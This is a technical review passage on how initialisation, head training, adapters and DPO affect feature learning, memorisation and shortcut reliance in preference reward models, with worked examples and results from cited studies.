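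Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers. They compared full fine-tuning, linear probing (training only the head) and a combination that trains the head first and then the whole network. Average accuracy on new images from the training distributions was 85.1 per cent for fine-tuning, 82.9 per cent for probing and 85.7 per cent for the combination. On ten test sets from other distributions, the averages were 59.3, 66.2 and 68.9 per cent, in the same order.

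Probing did better than fine-tuning on eight of these ten sets. The two exceptions were designed to resemble the training data closely. Fine-tuning also did better when the pretrained features were poorer. Fine-tuning still did worse than probing when it was stopped early. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached 61.3 per cent, compared with 67.1 per cent for probing.

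Their feature measurements support the explanation, though the difference is modest. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of image by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. Training the head first reduced both distances by a factor of 10 to 100.

The theorem covers a random head of any scale as well as a zero head, so making the head smaller doesn't remove the distortion in the linear case, but starting with a head that already suits the task does. For a reward model, the developer could get such a head by training it on frozen features before training the rest of the model. The policy's later responses correspond to the shifted test data in these experiments.

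### How long to train the head first

Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) argue in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* that the head should usually train for a while but stop before it converges. They write each change in an input's features as a sum over training examples. Each term is the product of three factors: the tangent kernel of the pretrained body, the gradient of the output with respect to the features (the "direction"), and the difference between the label and the prediction (the "energy").

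In a reward model, the head sets the direction in which the features move. The energy is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, so it starts at about 0.5. Training the head first lowers the starting energy by improving the predictions. Ren and colleagues prove that the average movement of the features is at most a constant times the average starting energy, although they call the bound loose.

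Noisy preference labels keep the energy well above zero. If a model predicted the raters' choice probabilities exactly, its average energy would equal the probability that two raters disagree. The labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time, so such a model's average energy would be 0.28. Some of this energy comes from labels that another rater would have reversed. Even if the head has been trained carefully, the remaining energy could cause the model to memorise those labels during a long run of full fine-tuning.

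The best amount of head training depended on how well the pretrained features suited the new task. The table gives some of Ren and colleagues' test accuracies on image classification.

| Pretraining data and new task | No head training | 200 epochs | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without labels, flower species | 77.0% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 with labels, flower species | 60.7% | 44.0% | 63.7% |
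| CIFAR-10 with labels, STL10 objects | 86.8% | 84.8% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet without labels, CIFAR-100 objects | 80.4% | 83.7% | 83.8% |

Features learned from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes of small images, were poor for telling flowers apart. A head on those frozen features reached only 7 per cent training accuracy, and starting from that head made the final network much worse. The researchers used validation data to choose the best length from a range that included both extremes, so the chosen length was likely to show some advantage. The gain of 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 is therefore weak evidence, but the gains on flowers are larger.

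They also found that an untrained head changed direction quickly at the start and pushed the features in inconsistent directions. This may apply less to a reward model whose head can turn by only 8 degrees, because the push would be steadier, though still random.

To see how much the features had changed, the researchers trained seven networks that started with different amounts of head training, then swapped their heads and bodies. Heads from the other networks worked poorly on bodies that had started with an untrained or barely trained head, but much better on bodies that had started with a longer-trained one. Moderate head training therefore adapted the features while preserving more of their original arrangement.

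### When fine-tuning follows a kernel

Pretraining may also make fine-tuning lazy, because a network that already has suitable features needs to change only slightly. Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 language-understanding tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They took the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights, derived a version for the Adam optimiser, and compared it with actual fine-tuning. When the input included a meaningful prompt, fine-tuning often behaved like the kernel method, but not on every task.

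With a suitable prompt, a language model can perform a new task as next-word prediction. For example, it can classify a film review by predicting "great" or "terrible" as the next word. This uses the pretrained language head, which already connects the hidden state to those words. A standard reward model replaces that head with a randomly initialised one, so the evidence for kernel behaviour applies less directly to it.

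A developer could give the reward head a more meaningful starting point, such as the language head's weights for "good" minus its weights for "bad". The findings on prompts suggest that training would then be more likely to follow the kernel. The reward model would also inherit the checkpoint's associations with those two words, including any shortcuts.

Malladi and colleagues used only a few examples per class and a single masked language model, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. A reward model may train on 100,000 comparisons, so its features have more opportunity to change. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) cites results in vision and language in which the kernel predicted about as well as fine-tuning, and treats the kernel as a substitute. However, similar accuracy does not show that the features stayed fixed, since a network can also reach it by changing its features.

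### Random weights in adapters

Adapters add a second choice of initial scale. LoRA, the most common kind, freezes a weight matrix W and adds a product BA, multiplied by a constant s. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a LoRA rank of 32, A and B together have 262,144 weights, 1.6 per cent as many as W.

Developers usually start A at random values and B at zero, so the adapter has no effect before training. At the first step, only B receives a gradient, because A affects the output only through B, which is still zero. If B then learns much faster than A, A acts as a fixed random projection of the layer's inputs. The adapter's output is then nearly linear in B, although the whole network's output may not be.

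In the simplest case, A and B are single numbers and their product must rise from 0 to 0.1. If A starts at 1, it ends at 1.005, so training changes B but barely changes A. If A starts at 0.1, it ends at 0.32, and both weights have to grow. A larger s has the same effect as a larger initial A, because the product then doesn't need to grow as much. This suggests that a large initial A or a large s makes the adapter lazier, as a large output multiplier does in the general theory.

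The scalar case does not account for rank. A low-rank adapter limits the directions in which a layer can change, but it can change the layer substantially in those directions. Cheng and Lippl found that a lower rank often improved accuracy on a ranking with a cycle, which is a reason not to treat low-rank fine-tuning as simply lazier fine-tuning.

### Implicit reward models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward head. It treats the model itself as an implicit reward model, whose score for a response is

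r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of its starting point, and β is a positive constant. Before training, the two models are identical, so every score is zero and no part of the function is random. Subtracting the frozen model's log probability has the same effect as subtracting the starting output in the two-weight network.

The constant β multiplies the output, and the theory of lazy training predicts that a smaller value makes training richer. With β = 0.1, a common setting, widening the gap to 1.1 requires the log ratio of the two responses' probabilities to change by 11. This multiplies the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's by about 60,000. In responses of 200 tokens, a change of 11 averages only 0.055 per token, so small changes in the model's token predictions may be enough.

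Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse DPO assuming that its tangent kernel stays fixed and that the linearised model can give every training comparison a positive gap. Under these assumptions, the weight change tends towards the direction that makes the smallest gap as large as possible. This direction depends only on the "support pairs", the comparisons that end up with the smallest gap. It is the direction of the least-L2 solution that lazy networks approach under logistic loss.

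Their second result is that, in five models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-9B, the DPO gradient was close to zero for 91 to 95 per cent of the weights, compared with 4 to 20 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response alone. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so if two responses begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel. This cancellation may disappear for responses that begin differently. It also doesn't carry over exactly to a standard reward model, which computes its score from the hidden state at the final token, where the two responses' hidden states differ.

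The support pairs emerge only after repeated training. Sasaki and Sato added up the size of the training signal that each of 1,000 comparisons received. After one epoch, the top tenth of comparisons had received 11 to 12 per cent of the total in all four models tested, so nearly every comparison had contributed about equally. By the third epoch, the top tenth's share was 52 per cent for Llama-3-8B and 44 per cent for Mistral-7B. Later epochs concentrate training on comparisons that the model still gets wrong or only narrowly right, which probably include many mislabelled ones. This fits the view that repeated epochs encourage memorisation, although the experiment didn't measure memorisation.

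They also compared the weights that matter most for helpfulness preferences with those that matter most for harmlessness preferences. In GPT-2 Small, the top 1 per cent of weights overlapped by 19 per cent under DPO and 55 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller overlap under DPO helps when developers merge separately trained models, because one task's changes interfere less with the other's. But when the kernel between two comparisons is small, learning one does little to improve the other. They acknowledge that the linear approximation may fail during DPO training of large models, so these patterns are consistent with lazy training but don't establish it.

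Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, derive how training on one comparison changes the gap in another. In their simplest case, each response is one token and only the language head changes. The effect of training comparison i on a new one is proportional to

σ(−rᵢ) × (token overlap) × (similarity of the prompts' hidden states),

where rᵢ is the current gap in comparison i. If the training comparison prefers "Yes" to "No", the token overlap is 2 for another comparison that prefers "Yes" to "No" and −2 for one that prefers "No" to "Yes". For a comparison between "True" and "False" it is zero, so the model learns nothing about it even if the prompts are almost identical.

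A standard reward model with frozen features doesn't have this restriction. Its kernel compares the hidden states of the responses themselves, so if the pretrained model represents "Yes" and "True" similarly, learning to prefer one also raises the score of the other. This is one reason an implicit reward model might generalise less well to responses with different wording. The difference would be smaller when long responses share many tokens, and when the whole network trains, because its hidden states can then change.

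Im and Li's guarantees cover finite training, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. This is closer to normal practice than Sasaki and Sato's limit of infinite training. Im and Li find that generalisation depends on how many different concepts the preferences involve. With more examples of each concept, the model needs less training to reach a given error. When a concept has only one or two comparisons, the comparisons for other concepts help little, so the model may have to memorise.

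### Values inherited from the checkpoint

If a reward model's features change little, its scores should reflect the language model it started from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* measured this by having ten reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It then compared the scores of words for agency (individual goals and ability) with those of words for communion (relationships with other people).

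Across 27 positively worded questions, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. In the Gemma models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens concerned communion and none concerned agency. In the Llama models, an average of 3.7 concerned communion and 2.3 concerned agency.

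The underlying language models already differed in the same way. The researchers treated the log ratio of a Llama 3 model's token probabilities to a Gemma 2 model's as an implicit reward, as in DPO. The raw ratio gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would use, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. In all 21 pairings, the weighted ratio was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the difference generally grew with model size.

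They then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings, using LoRA adapters of rank 32 for two epochs. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two was widest at the start of training, then narrowed and stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. On another dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. The difference shrank with more data, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it.

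Larger datasets also mean more training steps, from about 1,600 to 13,000 over that range with a batch size of 16. But the difference stopped shrinking partway through the run on 77,000 comparisons, which suggests that new comparisons contributed more than extra steps. In a further test, a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 comparisons.

These results fit the prediction that a lazily trained reward model keeps its checkpoint's emphasis, but the content of the training data could also explain them. Few people compare one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, so the data may hardly affect those scores, whether training is lazy or rich. The low-rank adapters may also have limited how much training changed the model. Varying the head scale or the learning rate while keeping the checkpoint and the data fixed could distinguish these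 explanations.

Some developers deliberately preserve the pretrained features. Yang and colleagues' "Generalizable Reward Models" (2024) keep the language head alongside the reward head and add a training penalty if the hidden states become less useful for generating text. This should limit distortion, because the features must still support text generation. It could also preserve the checkpoint's values. The inheritance study found a large difference between the Llama and Gemma versions of these models even after training on more than 630,000 preference comparisons. But the training data and methods differed from those in the study's own runs, so this result doesn't show that the penalty was the cause.

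### Differences between random seeds

Two reward models trained from the same checkpoint on the same data can still differ, because the random seed sets the head's starting weights and often the order of the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that both the starting weights and the data order affected their results, so they trained each reward model with between 3 and 10 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data.

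The random heads from two seeds are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016 for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Training therefore pushes the last hidden state in nearly unrelated directions in the two models. They may still rank ordinary responses similarly, since both fit the same labels. They are more likely to disagree about responses unlike any in the training set, where training has corrected less of the random starting score.

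Choosing the seed that does best on validation data can't detect such disagreements unless the data contains unfamiliar responses. The dataset that Huang and colleagues used helps here, because its training comparisons involve 47 pairings of the systems that wrote the summaries, while its validation comparisons involve 241.

Averaging over several seeds could cancel some of the random differences between heads, but it can't remove a tendency that every model inherits from the same checkpoint. The preference for agency or communion words is one such tendency, because it appeared consistently across models from the same family. To measure the effect of the head alone, an experimenter would have to fix the checkpoint and the order of the comparisons and change only the head's starting weights.

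## Measuring the memorisation of single comparisons

Researchers can measure how much a reward model memorises each comparison by training it many times on different parts of the same data. Verhoeven and colleagues did this with two preference datasets, and they know of no earlier study of memorisation in reward models. The models memorised comparisons with a clear winner the most. They also memorised cues specific to each dataset, and relied on simple properties such as length when scoring new responses. The study didn't vary the initial weight scale, but the same method could test its effect.

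### With and without the comparison

Counterfactual memorisation applies Feldman's definition to comparisons. It is the average probability the model assigns to the recorded choice across training runs that include the comparison, minus the average across runs that omit it. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.40, the memorisation value is 0.55. If they are 0.95 and 0.93, it is only 0.02, because the model can predict the choice from other comparisons. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

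The difference can mislead without the two probabilities behind it, as these invented cases show.

| Probability when included | Probability when absent | Difference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | The model stored an exception to what it learned elsewhere |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | The model learned a rule that covers the comparison |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | The model learned almost nothing about the comparison |
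| 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.28 | The model became more confident in a choice it already predicted |

In the second case the rule could be a preference feature or a shortcut, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them. The last case depends on how researchers define the probability. Feldman counts how often a model predicts the right label, so a model that always ordered the pair correctly would have a value of zero. Verhoeven and colleagues average the Bradley–Terry probability, so extra confidence also counts as memorisation.

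Leaving out one comparison at a time would take 289,500 training runs for PRISM, one of the two datasets, with five retrainings for each of its 57,900 comparisons. Researchers instead train on random subsets, so that each run provides evidence about every comparison. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues applied this method to language models with 400 training runs and found that the most memorised texts were generally unconventional, such as tables and passages in capital letters. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) instead uses influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

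### Twenty-five training runs on two datasets

Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each dataset. Each comparison was in the training set for 20 of the runs and absent from the other five.

In PRISM, about 1,400 users rated responses on a scale from 1 to 100. The responses in the first turn of a conversation came from 21 language models. In the English-language part of the other dataset, Community, about 770 users each chose the best of four responses from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each choice gives three comparisons, for a total of 137,000.

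The researchers built the reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, training LoRA adapters with about 2 per cent as many weights as the full model. They trained the models for one epoch to imitate preferred responses, then for three epochs on the comparisons. Validation accuracy was highest after the first epoch on the comparisons, then fell from 65 to 63 per cent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 per cent on Community. The researchers trained past this point to study memorisation. A reward model trained on the comparisons for only one epoch would probably memorise less.

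The researchers split the data by user, so each run included either all of a user's comparisons or none of them. The measured difference therefore reflects the effect of adding all of a user's data, on average about 41 comparisons in PRISM and 178 in Community, rather than a single comparison. Verhoeven and colleagues think this is unlikely to distort their findings, because memorisation varied much more within users than between them. But a user's comparisons can still raise one another's measured memorisation if they share responses or reflect the same tastes.

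To find out which comparisons the models memorised, the researchers annotated each response with 84 features, such as length, emotion and politeness, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They then trained a small neural network to predict the two probabilities and their difference. The network explained 56 per cent of the variation in the first probability on PRISM and 63 per cent on Community. It explained 39 per cent of the variation in the difference on PRISM and 33 per cent on Community.

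Finally, they used Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it. The table gives the average size of some contributions, ignoring their direction. "Margin" is how strongly users preferred the chosen response.

| Dataset | Feature group | Comparison included | Comparison absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM | Model identity | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
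| PRISM | Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Community | Margin | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Community | User background | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community | Length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

### What the reward models memorised

The margin strongly predicted memorisation in both datasets. In PRISM, a larger margin steadily raised the probability of the recorded choice when the comparison was in the training set, but had little effect when it was not, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, arguing that an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones.

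The training method may have contributed to the PRISM result. The PRISM loss included a term based on the user's margin, following a method from Meta's Llama 2. Meta had observed that this term improved performance on clearly different responses and worsened it on similar ones. The Community loss had no such term, but the researchers had to estimate that dataset's margins from the choices of several users who saw the same responses, so a small margin meant that these users disagreed. If one user prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, a scalar model's probabilities for the two choices add up to 1, so their average stays at 0.5 however much the model memorises.

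The second finding is that the reward models consistently scored some language models' responses higher than others' in PRISM, which compares responses from 21 language models. They did badly on new comparisons won by a model they usually scored low, and partly memorised such cases during training. The reward models seem to use each language model's style as a shortcut, but model identity may also partly stand in for quality, since some language models write better answers and the reward models' ordering of the 21 agreed closely with the users'.

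In Community, memorisation was high for users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom joined in a second recruitment wave. The researchers found no substantial difference in these users' English proficiency or choice of topics, and concluded that the models had memorised a trait of this group. Education and recruitment wave overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects, and the group may simply have had different preferences.

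The third finding is that the models overgeneralised simple rules. They tended to score longer, more complex and more compliant responses higher. When the preferred response was short or refused the request, they often had to memorise the choice. An analysis of the models' starting features supported this on PRISM, where the most strongly memorised comparisons tended to have very brief preferred responses, sometimes a single word.

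Length and complexity contributed at least twice as much when a comparison was absent from training as when it was included. Any model has to rely more on general rules when it has no stored information, so this difference alone doesn't prove overgeneralisation. Performance also fell when the preferred response went against the rule, which is stronger evidence of overgeneralisation.

The researchers repeated the experiment on PRISM with a model of 3 billion parameters and ten training runs. All three measures correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the same feature groups mattered most. The larger model memorised slightly more, but its predictions for comparisons absent from its training data were only a little better. Both models come from the same family, so the experiment provides little evidence about much larger reward models.

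### Can the Bradley–Terry loss explain the pattern?

Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the models memorise easy comparisons because widening an already correct gap safely lowers the Bradley–Terry loss. But widening a gap from 2 to 4 lowers the loss by only 0.11, while raising the gap on a difficult comparison from −2 to 0 lowers it by 1.43. The loss alone therefore doesn't explain why a model would memorise the easy cases more.

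This may be because gaps between scores add up. Suppose a model has no preference among four responses when they are left out of training, but when they are included it memorises a user's ranking by scoring each response 1 point above the next. For neighbouring responses, the probability of the user's choice rises from 0.5 to 0.73, so the memorisation value is 0.23. For the first and last responses, the gap is 3 points, the probability is 0.95 and the value is 0.45. The comparison with the largest margin therefore appears the most memorised, although the model has stored only one ranking.

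The tangent kernel offers another possible explanation. A small training step on a comparison widens its gap in proportion to the steepness of the loss times the kernel of the comparison with itself. This kernel is larger when the model represents the two responses very differently. If an easy comparison has a gap of 1 and a kernel of 4, one step with a learning rate of 1 raises its probability from 0.73 to 0.89. The same step raises the probability of a difficult comparison with a gap of 0 and a kernel of 1 from 0.50 to only 0.62, even though its loss is steeper.

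The initial scale could affect which comparisons a model memorises. A lazily trained model can't increase its kernel much, so subtle differences would be hard for it to memorise unless the pretrained checkpoint already represented them clearly. Richer training could amplify those differences and might shift memorisation towards the difficult comparisons.

This might not be an improvement. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports support for Feldman's theory in studies of images and language, but warns that memorising wrong patterns can reduce performance when noise is high. In Feldman's model, memorising a lone choice with a 60 per cent chance of being right brings only a fifth of the benefit of memorising a fully reliable one, because the recorded choice is only 20 percentage points more likely than the alternative. Comparisons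 with small margins probably have the least reliable labels.

A very low training loss on easy comparisons can come from shortcuts as well as from memorisation. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a reward model trained on the strongest preferences quickly reached a training loss near zero by learning surface patterns. Replacing the hard labels with softer ones kept the loss above zero and improved performance.

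### Repeated passes over the data

A reward model's test loss can start to rise after one epoch. Ouyang and colleagues found this with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Zhu and colleagues reproduced the effect with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They relabelled a dataset of helpful and harmless responses using the Bradley–Terry probabilities from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs. A scalar model generated the labels, so cycles in human preferences can't have caused the overfitting.

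Test loss can rise even when the model orders responses as accurately as before. If a model is right on 70 per cent of new comparisons and the gap between the two responses' scores is always 1, its average loss is 0.61. If further training widens every gap to 3 without changing the order, accuracy stays the same but the loss rises to 0.95. This may help explain why Gao and colleagues found no change in the quality of selected responses after four epochs. In Verhoeven and colleagues' runs, however, accuracy fell.

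Zhu and colleagues' remedy updates the labels between epochs. In their main setting, the new label is 30 per cent of the old label plus 70 per cent of the model's prediction, so a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.6 give a new label of 0.72. The test loss then kept falling until training converged, but they also restored the best checkpoint after each epoch, so the softer labels may not account for the whole improvement. In their simplified equations, endless training would move every label to 0.5 and every gap to zero, so the method still needs a stopping point.

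### Random and noisy labels

Researchers can directly test how much a network can memorise by replacing the real labels with random ones and checking how many the network fits. Feldman cites a result in which image classifiers fitted more than 90 per cent of random labels on the large ImageNet dataset.

A coin toss can decide which response in a comparison is labelled as preferred. No other comparison can help predict that label, so the expected probability the model gives it is exactly 0.5 when the comparison is left out of training. The average memorisation value is therefore the average probability on the training labels minus 0.5, which a single training run can estimate. The comparisons shouldn't form cycles, because a scalar model might then be unable to fit all the labels, however flexible it is.

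Published tests with noisy labels have mostly examined predictions on clean or held-out comparisons. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four datasets and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy. At the lower figure, a model with a best accuracy of 70 per cent, for example, would fall to 55 per cent, which is close to chance.

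Randomly flipping labels weakens a preference before reversing it. If people prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time and 30 per cent of labels are flipped, the data will favour A 66 per cent of the time. The best-fitting score gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66, but A still scores higher. Shen and colleagues observed probabilities moving towards 0.5 in this way as noise increased. A model that generalises from many comparisons can therefore tolerate substantial noise without memorising the flipped labels.

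*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern in two models trained for one epoch on 160,800 comparisons. DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, stayed above 61 per cent accuracy with up to 30 per cent of labels swapped, but its average gap halved when about 16 per cent were swapped. Gemma-2-2B's gap halved when about 33 per cent were swapped. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent swapped, so noise may have made the models rely more on length.

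Swapping half the labels removes all information about which response people preferred. Wu reports that the models' scores still correlated with response length, but gives two different rank correlations, 0.39 and 0.16. The labels couldn't have taught the models to favour length consistently, so the tendency probably came from the pretrained weights or the architecture.

Wu also swapped only the 30 per cent of comparisons with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the reward signal. Swapping the 30 per cent with the largest margins did much less damage. But *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that flipping the 20 per cent of labels with the weakest preferences helped the model learn. These results are hard to reconcile unless the two studies measured preference strength differently.

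Longer training doesn't necessarily remove the tolerance to noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters for five epochs. Their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84 per cent with clean labels, 76 per cent with half the labels random and 53 per cent with all labels random. Making half the labels random is much milder than flipping half, because a random choice between two options is still right about half the time. In *PaTaRM* (2025), flipping half the labels reduced a Bradley–Terry model to chance, as expected when the labels carry no information.

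Implicit reward models may be less robust to label noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward dropped sharply as the share of flipped labels grew. But chance-level or falling accuracy on new comparisons doesn't show whether a model memorised the noisy labels, since it could have fitted all of them or none. Researchers would also need to measure how well it fits the altered labels in its training set.

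### Applying the measure at several initial scales

Researchers could train reward models at several initialisation scales on the same subsets of comparisons. They should keep the checkpoint and data order fixed and compare models at the same training loss. Five scales with 25 runs each would take 125 runs.

How memorisation varies across comparisons could be more informative than the average. The earlier example used a diagonal linear network and 20 comparisons, each with a unique feature of size 10 and one with a reversed label. The table gives the memorisation values when training omits one comparison at a time.

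| Initial scale | Ordinary comparison | Reversed comparison | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Very small | 0 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

If reward models behaved the same way, a smaller initial scale would lower the average memorisation value but raise the values for mislabelled comparisons. A threshold of 0.5 would not show this difference, because no comparison reaches it at either scale.

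Measurements for single comparisons would be imprecise. If a probability varies between independent runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between its mean over 20 runs with the comparison and its mean over five without it has a standard error of 0.10. Averages over thousands of comparisons would be more precise, but differences between runs would still add some uncertainty.

A version that needs less compute would add a few thousand comparisons with random labels to the training set. One run at each scale would give an estimate of how strongly the model memorises random labels, and a few more seeds would show how much that estimate varies. Researchers could then do the full set of retrainings only at the scales that differ most.

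Interpreting the regression on response features would need more caution, because it finds correlations, not causes. Reversing the labels on randomly chosen comparisons, with both large and small margins, would be a more direct test. It would show whether the initial scale changes which exceptions the model can store, and how much storing them affects its predictions for similar comparisons.

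## Held-out tests that separate preference features from shortcuts and memorised pairs

Retraining a reward model without a comparison shows whether the model had memorised it, but not whether the rules it learned from other comparisons are preference features or shortcuts. To distinguish the two, researchers test the model on comparisons that differ from its training data in some chosen way. In published tests, new prompts lowered accuracy only slightly, but responses from new chatbots and comparisons from new datasets lowered it much more. A model that does well on average can still fail when a shortcut conflicts with the preference, or when a policy is trained against the reward model.

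### One dataset, eight tests

Suppose the same few chatbots write four responses, A, B, C and D, to each prompt in a training set. A has the most correct facts and D the fewest, and a response with more correct facts is always longer. Raters always prefer the response with more correct facts, and their ranking of all four gives six comparisons per prompt.

As in the earlier example with three scoring rules, a reward model could fit this training set perfectly by counting correct facts, measuring length, or looking up a stored score for each training response. The table gives each rule's accuracy on eight tests, counting a tie as half right. The figures are illustrative and depend on assumptions about the test data.

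| What the test holds out | Correct facts | Length | Stored scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random comparisons | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Prompts | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Chatbots | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| Users, with new responses | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| A whole dataset | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Pairings, linked by a chain | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pairings, with no link | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Comparisons in which length opposes accuracy | 100% | 0% | 50% |

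The first test holds out one of the six comparisons between each prompt's four responses, ranked A to D from best to worst. If A against C is held out, a lookup table that stores a score for each response still orders the two correctly, because the training data include A beating B and B beating C. If A against B is held out, both responses have the same record against C and D, so their stored scores are equal and the table is right only half the time, by chance. Half of the six pairs are neighbours like A and B, so the table scores 75 per cent overall, which a researcher could mistake for partial generalisation.

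With new prompts, every response is new, so the lookup table's accuracy falls to chance. The length rule still scores 100 per cent because the same chatbots wrote the answers. If new chatbots' more accurate response is the longer one only 70 per cent of the time, the length rule scores 70 per cent on them. Testing on new chatbots would also detect a model that had learned to recognise the style of the chatbots that usually won in training.

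New users may have different preferences. If they choose the more accurate response 90 per cent of the time, even a model that always prefers the more accurate response loses 10 points, so a drop on this test isn't evidence of a shortcut. The responses also have to be new, because a model that had memorised scores for the training responses would reach 90 per cent on them too.

A new dataset changes the prompts, chatbots and raters all at once. For the table, we assume that the new raters still prefer accuracy, but that the more accurate response is longer only 60 per cent of the time.

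The two tests on new pairings use responses that the model has already seen. In one, the model trains on A over B, B over C and C over D, and a lookup table of response scores then orders every other pair correctly. In the other, the model trains only on A over B and C over D. The lookup table gives A and C the same high score and B and D the same low one, so it gets A over D right, B over C wrong and the other two pairs tied. New pairings are therefore a weak test of a scalar reward model when a chain of training comparisons connects the responses. They are a stronger test of a joint comparator, which can store a separate answer for each pair, and the synthetic tasks with held-out combinations used them to test one.

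Only the final test gives all three rules different scores and puts the shortcut below chance. However, someone has to suspect that length is the shortcut before they can build this test.

### New prompts and new chatbots

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, separated the effect of new prompts from the effect of responses by new language models. They started from UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt from a pool of 17 language models. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, supplied all the labels, so rater disagreement and preference cycles could not affect the results.

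*Feature Learning and Memorisation in Reward Models: The Effect of Initialisation* trained reward models on two responses to each of 51,200 prompts. One test used the other two responses to the same prompts, and another used the remaining prompts in the dataset. The last two tests used new responses to both sets of prompts, generated by four language models outside the pool that produced the dataset's responses.

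They reported accuracy for the first test and Kendall's τ for the others. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so accuracy is (1 + τ)/2 when there are no ties. The results for the two smallest models, all expressed as accuracy, are as follows.

| Prompts | Chatbots | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama, regularised | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
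| Seen | Seen | 81.3% | 81.3% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| New | Seen | 80.8% | 81.0% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| Seen | New | 75.6% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| New | New | 75.3% | 76.0% | 77.8% | 77.9% |

Scores fall by at most half a point on new prompts but by about 5 or 6 points on new chatbots, so a developer who held out only prompts would have missed nearly all of the drop.

The drop could mean the reward models had learned cues tied to the original chatbots' styles. But the new comparisons may also have been harder. The original chatbots ranged from Pythia-12B to GPT-4, whereas the four new ones were all fairly small, recent chat models, whose responses may be closer in quality. Comparing accuracy on pairs with similar gaps in ArmoRM's scores would help separate these explanations.

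### Hidden-state lengths and the batch penalty

Hong and colleagues attribute the failures on new data to the lengths of the hidden states. A response's score is the length of the head's weight vector, times the length of the hidden state, times the cosine of the angle between them. The weight vector's length starts at about 1 and was still about 1 after training in every model they measured. Training therefore has to widen the gap between two responses' scores by changing the lengths of the hidden states or their angles to the weight vector.

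During training, the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses increased on average and became more variable. The gradient of the reward gap with respect to the head is the difference between the two hidden states, so the head contributes the square of this distance to a comparison's tangent kernel with itself. A large increase in the distance would mean that training had left the lazy regime, at least in this part of the kernel.

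Their remedy adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)².

They describe this penalty as pulling on each response in proportion to its own score, which would restrain extreme scores, but differentiating the formula shows that it pulls equally on every response in the batch, in proportion to the batch's average score. Scores of 50 and −50 average to zero, so the penalty doesn't act on them.

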